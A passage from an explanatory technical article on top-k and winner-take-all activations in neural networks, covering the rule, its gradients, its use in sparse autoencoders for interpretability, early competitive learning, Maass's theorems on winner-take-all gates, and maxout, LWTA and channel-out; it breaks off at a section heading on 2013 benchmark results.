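# Winner-take-all and top-k activations in the hidden layers of neural networks

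## What a top-k activation does

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to compute one score for each of its units (also called neurons). An activation function then turns the scores into the values for the next layer. One of the most common, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps each positive score and sets each negative one to zero, regardless of the other units' scores. For each input, a top-k activation instead compares all the scores in the layer, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. A hidden layer (one between the input and the output) with thousands of units may therefore pass on only eight nonzero numbers.

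The idea is older than modern deep learning. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, trace it to Grossberg's 1982 work on networks that pick out the largest of N numbers, and to Majani and colleagues, who extended the task to the K largest in 1989 and coined the name K-winners-take-all. Winner-take-all usually means k = 1, while k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) and top-k mean the same rule for any k. Researchers have since used the rule in image classifiers to make them harder to fool, and more recently in language models in the hope of making the units easier to interpret.

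### The rule, worked through

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, write the rule with a threshold. Let x = (x_1, …, x_d) be the scores of a layer with d units, and let τ_k(x) be the k-th largest of them. The output is

y_i = f(x_i) if x_i ≥ τ_k(x), and y_i = 0 otherwise,

where f is an ordinary activation function, such as ReLU, that acts on each number separately. The threshold is itself one of the scores, so it moves with every input. A unit that scores 1.9 may win on one text and lose on the next, where other units score higher.

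If six units have the scores (2.1, 0.3, 1.9, −0.5, 2.0, 0.1) and k = 2, the threshold τ_2(x) is the second-largest score, 2.0, and the output is (2.1, 0, 0, 0, 2.0, 0). ReLU would keep five of the scores and output (2.1, 0.3, 1.9, 0, 2.0, 0.1). The third unit's score of 1.9 is only 0.1 below the threshold, but top-k sets it to zero, just as it does the fourth unit's −0.5.

If two units tie at the threshold, both satisfy the inequality and more than k values are kept. Xiao and colleagues break the tie in favour of the unit that comes first in the list. If fewer than k scores are positive, a negative number is kept too, unless f is a ReLU, which sets it to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that adding the ReLU made no visible difference to their training curves, because the k largest scores are almost always positive for any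 reasonable k.

### Jumps and gradients

If the third score now rises from 1.9 to 2.05, the third unit overtakes the fifth, and the output becomes (2.1, 0, 2.05, 0, 0, 0). A change of 0.15 in one score has changed two outputs by about 2 each. The outputs stay the same until the third score reaches 2.0, and then both change at once. The next layer multiplies each incoming value by its own column of weights and adds the results, so one column drops out of the sum and another enters it, multiplied by about 2.

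Xiao and colleagues note that such a jump can be arbitrarily large, since the two columns may differ by any amount, and that it tends to be larger when k is a smaller share of the layer. Units swap at the threshold, and a smaller k makes the threshold higher. In the example, the threshold is 2.0 for k = 2. For k = 4, the last place would lie between the scores 0.3 and 0.1, and a swap there would move the outputs by only about 0.3. ReLU avoids these jumps because a unit's output starts from zero when it switches on.

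As long as the same units win, a top-k activation is linear, because it copies the winners' scores and sets the rest to zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) used no other activation function, so the choice of winners was the only nonlinear step in the network. A deep network of this kind is piecewise linear, with one linear function for each combination of winners across its layers. Its output generally jumps when the winners change, unlike that of a ReLU network, which is also piecewise linear but continuous.

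Setting the losers to zero also determines how the layer learns. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the network's error, then adjusts the weight slightly to reduce that error. A tiny change in a winner's score changes its output, but a loser's output stays at zero. In symbols, ∂y_i/∂x_i = f′(x_i) for the winners and 0 for all other units. Makhzani and Frey's algorithm includes this as a separate step that sends the error back through only the k largest activations.

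In the example, only the first and fifth units learn from this input, whereas ReLU would have sent a gradient to five units. The gradient is zero for the weights leading into a losing unit, however narrowly it lost. It is also zero for the weights leading out, because their gradient is proportional to the unit's value, which is zero. Even if the third unit would have worked better for this input than the fifth, the gradient does not raise the third unit's score, because it describes only the linear piece the network is currently on. A unit that rarely wins therefore gets few updates and may end up dead.

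### Units, features and superposition

Much of the recent interest in top-k layers comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network represents internally. A unit is one coordinate of a hidden layer, like the third number in the example. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "text in German". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) concede in *Toy Models of Superposition* that an exact definition is difficult. Under their working definition, a property is a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit to it, which they admit is slightly circular.

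A monosemantic unit responds to one feature. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) describe a unit that fires on loud sounds ("loud noise", "loud bang") in a small language model they trained on children's stories. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a unit is hard to use as evidence because an observer cannot tell from its activity alone which of its features is present.

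The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

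Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along the next direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, even though that direction's feature is absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. An activation function can filter it out as long as only one feature appears at a time, because 0.31 is well below 1. But if two features that are not neighbours appear together at strength 1, their directions add up to a vector of length about 0.62 that points at the corner between them. The feature at that corner would produce the same vector if it appeared alone at strength 0.62, so the network cannot distinguish the two cases. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are rare enough that they seldom appear together.

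The activation function also affects whether features line up with individual units. In a layer without one, all the directions can be rotated and the next layer can undo the rotation, so no single coordinate is special. A function that acts on each coordinate breaks this symmetry and makes features more likely to line up with units. According to Elhage and colleagues, this alignment isn't guaranteed and often doesn't happen.

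Researchers have mostly dealt with superposition after training. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide network in which only a few units are active at a time, to reconstruct the activations of a finished model. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, for example, decomposes a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A transcoder is also wide and sparse, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from its input. It can therefore replace the layer, as *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains, whereas an SAE only describes the activations at one point.

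Many SAEs use a top-k activation. In the version of Gao and colleagues, the encoder computes z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) from a model's activations x, and the decoder reconstructs them as W_dec z + b. Earlier SAEs reached sparsity through a penalty on the size of the activations, which had to be tuned and also pushed all values towards zero. With top-k, the researcher chooses the number of active units directly. An SAE is added to a model that has already learned without it. A top-k hidden layer uses the same formula but is part of the model during training, so the model has to make its predictions through the few units that win.

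Neurons in ordinary networks are also less polysemantic than the standard account suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they could control a model's subject–verb agreement through about a hundred neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested how well one can tell neurons apart by the texts that activate them. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably worse across the full range of activations. Keeping only the largest values may therefore remove some of the ambiguity even in a model trained without competition between neurons.

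### Variants of the rule

The number k can be fixed, or it can be a share of the layer's width. Xiao and colleagues choose a share γ and set k to γN, rounded down, for a layer with N units, because the layers of an image classifier differ in size and a fixed k would keep a larger share of a small layer than of a large one. Takahashi and colleagues keep 64 values in hidden states of both 1,024 coordinates (about 6%) and 2,048 coordinates (about 3%). The main model of Korznikov and colleagues keeps 8 of 8,192 units active in each top-k layer, while Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, generally keep one value in four. The shares kept in these last two settings differ by a factor of 256, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

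Some versions discard the scores and output only which units won. *Modeling Winner-Take-All Competition in Sparse Binary Projections* (Li, 2019) assigns 1 to the top k units and 0 to the rest. This line of work is modelled on the fruit fly's sense of smell. An algorithm based on it expands 50 numbers that describe an odour into 2,000, then sets all but the highest 5% to zero. The remaining 100 serve as a tag for the odour.

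Another choice is whether a strongly negative score can win. AbsTopK, which Zhu, Khalili and Zhu proposed for SAEs (*AbsTopK*, 2025), selects the k scores with the largest absolute values and keeps their signs. One unit can then represent both ends of a contrast. In their example, a unit is positive on "man" and negative on "woman", where ordinary top-k would need two units or lose one side. They also report better reconstruction at most of the sparsity levels they tried. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the opposite on activations from a small language model and an image model, and suggests that different training procedures may explain the disagreement. Gao and colleagues use AbsTopK inside the layers of their weight-sparse models.

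The competition can also be limited to part of a layer or extend beyond one layer or one input. Local winner-take-all (LWTA) divides a layer into small fixed groups and keeps one winner in each. The table shows the results of applying LWTA and the earlier rules to the example scores.

| Rule | Output for (2.1, 0.3, 1.9, −0.5, 2.0, 0.1) |
|---|---|
| ReLU | (2.1, 0.3, 1.9, 0, 2.0, 0.1) |
| Winner-take-all (k = 1) | (2.1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
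| Top-k, k = 2 | (2.1, 0, 0, 0, 2.0, 0) |
| Binary top-k, k = 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| LWTA, groups of two | (2.1, 0, 1.9, 0, 2.0, 0) |
| Top-k, k = 4 | (2.1, 0.3, 1.9, 0, 2.0, 0) |
| AbsTopK, k = 4 | (2.1, 0, 1.9, −0.5, 2.0, 0) |

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, select the largest values across a batch, the group of inputs that a network processes together in training. From n inputs they keep the n × k largest values overall. If a second input with the scores (0.4, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0) joins the first and k = 2, the four largest values are 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.4, so the first input keeps three units and the second keeps one. In their SAEs, the number of units kept ranged from one on some inputs to more than 80 on others. Because each input's result depends on the other inputs in the batch, after training they switch to a fixed threshold, estimated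 from the smallest values kept. *Cross-Layer TopK* instead ranks the units of all L layers of a transcoder together for each token (a word or piece of a word) and keeps the L × k highest.

### Why few active units might or might not mean clear ones

The hope behind top-k language models, as Korznikov and colleagues put it, is that when a layer is wide and k is small, "each neuron must specialise". The output of their layer is a sum of k vectors, one from each winning unit. Whatever input makes a unit win, it contributes the same vector, varying only in size. If the loud-sounds unit also won on recipes, it would push the model's prediction in the same direction in both cases, and only seven other active units could correct the mistake, compared with hundreds or thousands in an ordinary layer. Width also encourages specialisation, because with 8,192 units there is less need to use any one of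 them for two purposes.

A top-k activation limits how many units are active, but not what they represent. Six units with k = 2 allow 15 different pairs of winners, and 8,192 units with k = 8 allow about 5 × 10^26 different sets. A network could use a combinatorial code, representing a feature by a set of winners and reusing each unit in the sets for other features. Each unit would then be inactive on nearly all inputs, but someone who examined units one at a time would still find that each was active on unrelated texts.

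## Early competitive networks and the computing power of one winner-take-all gate

With k = 1, only one unit in a group is active at a time, so the group cannot use a combinatorial code. The early experiments with competing units used this simplest case. One was "Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning", a 1985 paper by David Rumelhart and David Zipser that Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) included in *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Its units competed to respond to input patterns, without labels or an error signal.

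### Forerunners

A failure from the late 1950s explains part of the rule. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron (an early trainable network), tried to make one sort patterns into two classes without a teacher. His first rule raised the weights on the input lines that were active for one class and lowered those for the other. Eventually, every pattern ended up in the same class. According to Rumelhart and Zipser, this happened because the weights could grow without limit, so whichever class started with more patterns received more reinforcement and eventually took in the rest. Rosenblatt fixed this by shrinking all the weights by a fixed fraction before each increase.

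The learning rule that Rumelhart and Zipser adopted comes from Christoph von der Malsburg's 1973 model of how cells in the visual cortex come to respond to lines of a particular orientation. Stephen Grossberg (1976) used units that excite themselves and inhibit their neighbours to produce the competition. He also proved that each pattern eventually keeps the same winner if the patterns are sparse enough or the units numerous enough. Kunihiko Fukushima's cognitron (1975), a multilayer network, strengthened a connection only if the receiving unit was more active than the units around it. In Teuvo Kohonen's self-organising map (1982), the winner's neighbours also move towards the input, so units that lie close together come to respond to similar inputs.

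### Only the winner moves

In the version that Rumelhart and Zipser studied, each input is a list of zeros and ones. The units form clusters, and all the units in a cluster receive the same input lines. The unit with the highest score in its cluster outputs 1 and the others output 0. Every weight is positive, and the weights into each unit add up to 1, so a unit can gain weight on one line only by giving it up on another. After each input, the weight w_ij from input line i to unit j changes by

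Δw_ij = g (c_i / n − w_ij) if unit j wins, and Δw_ij = 0 if it loses.

Here c_i is 1 if line i is active and 0 if not, n is the number of active lines, and g is the learning rate. Each update reduces every weight of the winning unit by a fraction g and divides the total amount removed equally among the weights of the active lines.

Suppose a cluster has two units and four input lines. Unit A has the weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and unit B has (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). The pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) gives A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.3, so A wins. With g = 0.2, A's weights first shrink to (0.32, 0.24, 0.16, 0.08), which frees a total of 0.2. The two active lines each gain 0.1, so the new weights are (0.42, 0.34, 0.16, 0.08). A's score for this pattern rises to 0.76, and its score for the opposite pattern (0, 0, 1, 1) falls from 0.3 to 0.24. B's weights stay the same, so B now wins the opposite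 pattern by a larger margin.

In a top-k layer trained by gradient descent, too, a loser learns nothing from an input. But there the network's error determines which way the winner's weights move, while here they always move towards the input. The weights settle when the average change is zero. If all patterns have the same number n of active lines, this happens at

w_ij = (1/n) × P(line i is active | unit j wins).

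A unit's weights are then a scaled average of the patterns it wins, so those patterns determine what the unit represents. Which patterns it wins depends on how the patterns overlap, how many units are in the cluster and partly on the random starting weights.

### What the units learned

Rumelhart and Zipser's simplest patterns were dipoles, each made by activating two adjacent lines in a 4 × 4 grid of 16 input lines. There were 24 possible dipoles. The network's only information about the grid was which lines came on together. After 400 presentations, a cluster of two units had divided the grid into two coherent halves, usually with a horizontal or vertical border and occasionally with a diagonal one.

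This happens because the patterns overlap. A unit that wins the pattern with lines 1 and 2 active gains weight on line 2, which makes it more likely to win the pattern with lines 2 and 3 active. It therefore comes to win adjacent pairs. Rumelhart and Zipser showed that the most stable arrangement minimises the sum of B_j / N_j over the units, where N_j is the number of patterns that unit j wins and B_j, the length of its border, is the number of cases in which another unit wins a neighbouring pattern. This favours short borders. It also favours equal shares, because two units have the same border B, and for a given B the sum B/N_1 + B/N_2 is smallest when N_1 = N_2.

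A single winner per cluster did not guarantee that each unit would respond to one connected region of the grid. In a cluster of four units, after 4,000 presentations, three units each responded to a compact square region, but the fourth responded to two regions that did not touch. This arrangement was slightly worse than the best possible one, but it was stable enough to persist.

The next experiments used a 7 × 14 grid with room for two letters side by side. The patterns were AA, AB, BA and BB. A cluster of two units learned to detect the letter in one position. In some runs, one unit won whenever the first letter was A and the other whenever it was B. In other runs, the units did the same for the second letter. When the cluster had four units, with the same inputs and learning rule, each unit won on one of the four pairs and so became a word detector.

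When A or B could appear in the first position and A, B, C or D in the second, clusters of two units always sorted the pairs by their first letter, and clusters of four sorted them by their second. With single letters from the set A, B, E and S, two units grouped A with E and B with S, because those letters shared the most points in the font. Rumelhart and Zipser overrode this grouping by adding a second letter as a cue. They trained the cluster on AA, BA, SB and EB, then removed the second letter, and the units grouped A with B and S with E.

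Lines were harder, and two units typically failed to divide the six horizontal and six vertical lines of a 6 × 6 grid by orientation, as a person naturally would. Each unit took three horizontal lines and three vertical ones, because the rule's measure of similarity depends on shared points. Two horizontal lines share none, whereas a horizontal line crosses every vertical one, so a line is more similar to those of the other orientation than to those of its own.

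Rumelhart and Zipser also tried a cue here. Beside the first grid they placed a second, which showed one fixed horizontal line whenever the first grid held any horizontal line, and one fixed vertical line whenever it held any vertical line. A cluster of two units learned only the cue and responded at random once it was removed. In a cluster of four, two units divided the vertical lines between them and the other two divided the horizontal lines, and they continued to do so without the cue. When two clusters of four fed a third layer of two units, one top unit came to respond to all vertical lines and the other to all horizontal lines. Each line activated one unit in each cluster, so the top layer in effect received a dipole, and two of these pairs could share a unit only if their lines had the same orientation.

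### Units that never won

The letters covered only a small part of their grid, and many input lines never came on. A unit that started with most of its weight on those lines would score low on every pattern. Since only winners learn, it could never move its weight to more useful lines and would stay dead, while another unit won every pattern.

Rumelhart and Zipser used two remedies. In leaky learning, the losers also move towards the input, but at about a tenth of the winner's learning rate. With a rate of 0.02, unit B in the example above would shift from (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.108, 0.206, 0.294, 0.392), and its score for the pattern it lost would rise from 0.3 to 0.314. A unit that always loses therefore drifts slowly towards the patterns that occur, until it is close enough to win some of them.

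The other remedy gives each unit an adjustable threshold, similar to a mechanism that Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro proposed in 1982. The unit whose score exceeds its threshold by the most wins. Each unit lowers its threshold when it loses and raises it when it wins, so every unit wins eventually. Later networks with boosting use a similar idea. The two remedies worked about equally well in the letter experiments. The analysis of the equilibrium still holds under leaky learning if the losers' learning rate is small enough, but adjustable thresholds are harder to analyse and may distort the competition, because a unit can win on a pattern that suits another unit better.

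### Circuits that find the winners

Rumelhart and Zipser took the competition as given. Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa (1988), in *On the K-Winners-Take-All Network*, analysed a circuit that carries it out for any number of winners. Each of the circuit's N nodes inhibits all the others and has an output between −1 and +1. The nodes start from the N numbers to be compared and change continuously until the network comes to rest. If K nodes end up near +1 and the other N − K near −1, their outputs add up to about 2K − N. Feeding exactly 2K − N into every node makes such states the only stable ones, provided the nodes respond steeply enough to their inputs.

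With N = 4 and K = 2, the external input is 0. Starting from (0.3, −0.4, 0.7, 0.1), the network settles with its first and third nodes positive and the other two negative. Majani and colleagues proved that the K nodes with the largest starting values always win, because no node can overtake another as the network settles. They also noted that the circuit can add up all the outputs once and send the negated sum back to every node, which takes a number of connections proportional to N instead of a separate connection for every pair of nodes.

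In the same year, *Winner-Take-All Networks of O(N) Complexity*, by Lazzaro, Ryckebusch and colleagues, described chips that saved connections in a similar way. Each unit added a current to one common wire, and the voltage on that wire inhibited all the units. Circuits with more than 170 inputs worked in systems for locating sounds and for judging depth from two images. The losers' outputs fell to about zero, while the winner's output was proportional to the logarithm of its input, so the chip kept some information about the winner's strength that a binary output would discard. A variant restricted the inhibition to nearby units, so that there could be several winners in different places.

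### How many ordinary gates a competition takes

Engineers had built many such chips for particular tasks by the end of the 1990s, but Maass (2000) knew of no general theory of what a competitive stage can compute. His paper, *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, compares such a stage with the threshold gate, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. His winner-take-all and k-winners gates output 1 for each winner and 0 for every other input.

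Threshold gates can find the largest of n inputs in two layers. The first layer has one gate for each pair of inputs, which determines the larger of the two. The second has one gate for each input, which checks whether that input won all its comparisons. This takes n(n − 1)/2 + n gates. Maass proved that for n ≥ 3 no feedforward circuit of threshold gates can use fewer, whatever its weights or number of layers. This holds even though the first-layer gates compare only two numbers each, while a threshold gate could weigh hundreds.

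The proof shows that each pair of inputs needs its own gate. Suppose two inputs are almost equal and well above the rest, and one then overtakes the other by a tiny amount. The winner changes, so some gate that reads the inputs must switch. Maass chooses the other inputs so that small changes in them switch no gate, and makes the overtaking step so small that it affects the gates even less than those changes would. A gate that also read a third input could therefore not have switched, so the gate that did must read these two inputs and no others. None of these pairwise gates can also be one of the n output gates, so the total is at least one gate per pair plus n.

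For 170 inputs the minimum is 14,535 threshold gates, whereas a chip of the kind that Lazzaro and colleagues built has 340 transistors. The comparison is loose, because Maass's theorem concerns feedforward circuits that find the exact winner for all real inputs. The chip finds the winner approximately and uses connections within a layer, which Maass's circuits do not have. He also extended the bound to circuits with such connections, showing that if the number of threshold gates grows only in proportion to n, the computing time must grow at least in proportion to n.

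### One gate in place of two layers

Maass's best-known result goes in the other direction: he proved that a single k-winners gate can replace any two-layer circuit of threshold gates with m real or binary inputs and one binary output. The gate is applied to weighted sums of the same inputs, with only positive weights, and its output matches the circuit's except on a set of inputs of measure zero. In particular, one such gate can compute any Boolean function, meaning any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each list of bits. If the original circuit has integer weights, and its size and weights are bounded by a polynomial in m, the same is true of the new circuit.

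The construction begins by turning the output gate into a counter. By copying hidden gates and replacing some with their negations, Maass arranges that the circuit outputs 1 exactly when at least q of its n hidden gates are on. Hidden gate j is on if P_j − N_j ≥ Θ_j, where P_j collects the terms with positive weights, N_j collects the absolute values of the terms with negative weights, and Θ_j is the threshold. The same condition reads

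0 ≥ Θ_j + N_j − P_j.

Each hidden gate now compares 0 with one of n other numbers and is on when 0 is at least as large. The number of gates that are on therefore equals how many of the n numbers are no larger than 0. So the circuit outputs 1 exactly when 0 is among the n − q + 1 largest of all n + 1 numbers, which a k-winners gate with k = n − q + 1 can detect.

The competitors still contain the negative terms −P_j, so Maass adds P = P_1 + … + P_n to every competitor, which leaves their order, and hence the winners, unchanged. The number 0 becomes S_0 = P, and the others become S_j = Θ_j + N_j + (P − P_j), in which P_j cancels out and no input has a negative weight. This would not work for an ordinary threshold gate, because it compares its sum with a fixed number.

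One example of the method is computing the "exclusive or" of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No single threshold gate can compute it, but a network with two hidden gates can. One gate switches on if z_1 − z_2 ≥ 0.5, the other switches on if z_2 − z_1 ≥ 0.5, and the network outputs 1 if at least one is on. Here n = 2 and q = 1, so k = 2. The three sums are S_0 = z_1 + z_2, S_1 = 0.5 + 2z_2 and S_2 = 0.5 + 2z_1, and the output is 1 if S_0 is among the two largest.

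| z_1 | z_2 | S_0 | S_1 | S_2 | Rank of S_0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | third | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | second | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | second | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | third | 0 |

The exceptions come from the negations. The opposite of "at least Θ" is "less than Θ", and a threshold gate cannot express the strict inequality, so the new circuit may err where a sum exactly equals its threshold. These points lie on at most n hyperplanes, which have no volume. For any finite set of inputs, such as all lists of m bits, small shifts in the thresholds move the hyperplanes so that they contain none of the inputs, but over all real inputs some exceptions are unavoidable.

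A deeper layered threshold circuit, of even depth d, can likewise be replaced by d/2 layers of k-winners gates, each applied to positive weighted sums, again except on a set of measure zero. Maass notes in *Neural Computation with Winner-Take-All as the only Nonlinear Operation* that two layers of threshold gates can also replace the competitive circuit, but the number of gates is then quadratic in the number of weighted sums. The k-winners gate therefore computes no functions that two ordinary layers could not, but it performs many comparisons in a single gate. Legenstein and Maass (2002) found in *Neural circuits for pattern recognition with small total wire length* that adding a few winner-take-all gates also greatly reduced the number of threshold gates needed for a specific task, recognising whether one local feature lies to the left of another.

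### Continuous functions and sigmoidal units

For outputs between 0 and 1, Maass uses a soft winner-take-all gate. Each output depends on the rank of its input:

r_i = π((number of inputs x_j with x_i ≥ x_j, minus n/2) / k),

where π leaves values between 0 and 1 as they are and rounds anything outside that range to 0 or 1. With n = 10 and k = 4, an input that is at least as large as seven of the ten (counting itself) gets (7 − 5)/4 = 0.5. Only the order of the inputs matters. Doubling all of them would change nothing, whereas a top-k activation would pass on the doubled scores.

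Maass proved that one soft gate, applied to enough positively weighted sums (plus constants), can approximate any continuous function from a closed and bounded set of inputs to the interval [0, 1] to within any error ε > 0 everywhere on the set. The result still holds if π is replaced with any continuous curve that is 0 below 0, rises strictly from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. This matters for hardware, where an exactly linear response is hard to build.

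The classical theorem of this kind concerns sigmoidal units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as their weighted sum increases. A single hidden layer of these units can approximate any continuous function on such a set, if the weights may be positive or negative. Maass's proof starts from such a network, with a piecewise linear version of the sigmoid. It approximates each hidden unit with a staircase of threshold gates, then counts the gates that are on, as before. The number of weighted sums therefore depends on the number of sigmoidal units in the original network, the range of its output weights and the accuracy required. The construction replaces many nonlinear units, each applied to one sum, with a single nonlinear operation applied to all the sums, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a smaller network.

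Maass was partly motivated by biology. At most 15% of the neurons in the cortex are inhibitory, they mostly act on their immediate neighbours, and it is unclear how much learning changes their connections. Ordinary network models nevertheless use negative weights as freely as positive ones. In Maass's circuits, inhibition only runs the competition and can stay fixed, and adjusting the positive weights is enough to compute any function the theorems cover.

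### What the theorems leave open about learning

Maass shows that suitable positive weights exist, but he gives no learning rule for finding them. His constructions start from a network that already computes the desired function. Gradient descent could not train his gates as they stand, because their outputs depend only on the order of the sums. A tiny change in a weight almost never alters that order, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A top-k activation avoids this problem by passing on the winners' scores.

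Rumelhart and Zipser's rule learns without a target. It groups patterns by overlap, so on the 6 × 6 grid it did not separate horizontal lines from vertical ones until they added a cue.

The units in Maass's circuits are also far from representing one feature each. The sum S_j contains the positive terms of every hidden gate except gate j, so recording when S_j wins would reveal little about gate j alone. The information about gate j is in whether S_j is above or below S_0.

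## Competition inside small groups of units

In 2013 three research teams used gradient descent to train image classifiers with competing hidden units. They confined the competition to groups of a few units, often just two, and differed in what each group passed to the next layer.

### One group, three designs

*Compete to Compute*, by Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, describes local winner-take-all (LWTA) networks. In each group, the unit with the highest score keeps its value and its position, and the others output zero. If units A and B form a group and score 3 and 1, the group outputs (3, 0). If a unit in the next layer has weights of 0.5 on A and −1 on B, it receives 1.5. If B's score then rises to 4, the group outputs (0, 4) and the next unit receives −4.

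In *Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013), each group passes on only its maximum, with no information about which unit produced it. The group outputs 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. The connection to the next unit has a single weight, whichever unit wins, so with a weight of 0.5 the next unit receives 1.5 and then 2. Maxout is therefore the same as LWTA in which all units in a group share their outgoing weights. This sharing also removes the jump. As B's score passes 3, the maxout signal stays at 1.5, while the LWTA signal drops from 1.5 to −3.

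Wang and JaJa (2013), in *From Maxout to Channel-Out*, kept the winner's position because it selects a path through the next layer's weights. Their selection rule can take the largest score, the largest absolute value or the several largest scores. All their experiments used the largest score, which makes the group compute the same thing as LWTA. They developed the idea independently and acknowledged the similarity.

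| Scores of A and B | Two ReLUs | LWTA | Maxout | Channel-out (largest absolute value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) |
| 3, 4 | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | 4 | (0, 4) |
| 1, −3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, −3) |
| −1, −2 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | (0, −2) |

Two ReLUs can both be on or both be off, but an LWTA pair always has exactly one winner, even if both scores are negative. Some gradient therefore reaches every LWTA group on every input. A losing unit can also start to win because training has lowered its rival's score. This cannot happen to a ReLU, because its score is compared only with the constant 0.

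Goodfellow and colleagues tested the effect of adding a constant 0 to each group's competition. They trained two-layer networks with 1,200 linear units per layer in groups of five, using dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely on any one of them. With the 0, 17.6% of the units in one layer and 39.2% in the other never won, compared with only 2 of all 2,400 units without it.

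Wang and JaJa argued that separate outgoing weights also help learning. If reducing the error requires a lower output from a maxout group, lowering the winner's score helps only until the other unit wins, and the updates may then alternate between the two. In a channel-out group, a change of winner also changes the outgoing weights, so the new path may need a different correction and can learn separately. Their argument assumes a single example shown repeatedly, with the layers above held nearly fixed, and they did not measure the effect directly.

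### What the maximum can compute

A maxout unit with k competitors computes

h(x) = max(w_1·x + b_1, …, w_k·x + b_k).

Each term is a linear function plus a constant, so the function has a constant slope wherever the same competitor wins. Its graph is made of flat pieces that meet without gaps, and it is convex, so it only bends upwards. With one input, max(0, x) gives a ReLU and max(x, −x) gives the absolute value. With more competitors, the function can approximate a parabola. Training therefore determines the shape of the activation function as well as the weights.

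One maxout unit can only produce convex functions, but two are enough for the rest. Goodfellow and colleagues used two known results: flat pieces can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired, and any continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces is the difference of two convex ones. Each convex function is one maxout unit, and the next layer subtracts them. For example, a tent that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1 is

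max(0, x + 1, 2x) − max(0, 2x).

This gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 4 − 4 = 0 at x = 2. The theorem needs only two units, but the number of competitors inside each may have to grow without limit as the permitted error shrinks. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) connects this theory to the architecture behind current language models, with a three-layer transformer that approximates a maxout layer to any accuracy.

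Wang and JaJa proved a similar theorem for a single channel-out group, which can also approximate functions with jumps, with an average squared error as small as desired. Their proof divides the input space into a fine grid and chooses the incoming weights so that a different unit wins in each cell. Each unit's outgoing weight then scales its score to the target function's value in that cell. The group works like a lookup table in which the winner's identity is the address. Each unit therefore has one clear meaning, but the group needs one unit per cell. The theorem does not imply that training will produce this arrangement.

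### A fixed share of winners

If a layer has N units in groups of U, exactly N/U of them win on each input (barring ties). Finding the winner in a group takes U − 1 comparisons and no information from other groups. A top-k activation has to find a threshold for the whole layer, which can take longer than the computation it is meant to save. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) reports training-step times for one block of a 9-billion-parameter language model. The ordinary block took 33 milliseconds. Keeping about 512 of its 24,576 units took 89 milliseconds with an earlier approximate selection method and 38 with the paper's faster one. Groups of 48 would also produce 512 winners, with 47 comparisons in each group.

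The drawback is that each group has a fixed number of winners. If two units in the same group both fit an input well, one loses, even if a unit with a much lower score wins in another group. Two features that often occur together therefore need units in different groups. Maxout also has a fixed number of winners, and its gradient is sparse, but its output is not, because every group passes on a number.

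Recent work on language models uses small groups for speed. Some graphics processors multiply matrices faster when at least two of every four consecutive entries are zero. *ELAS* (2026) enforces this "2:4" pattern during training by applying a squared ReLU, which already sets most values to zero, and then keeping the two largest absolute values in each group of four. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) measured 84% to 98% zeros in a 7-billion-parameter model and reported no loss of accuracy from the pattern. If 90% of values were zero, independently of one another, only about one group in 270 would have more than two nonzero values. The competition therefore changes very little here, so the reported accuracy is weak evidence about groups in which competition regularly sets units to zero.

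### Results on the benchmarks of 2013

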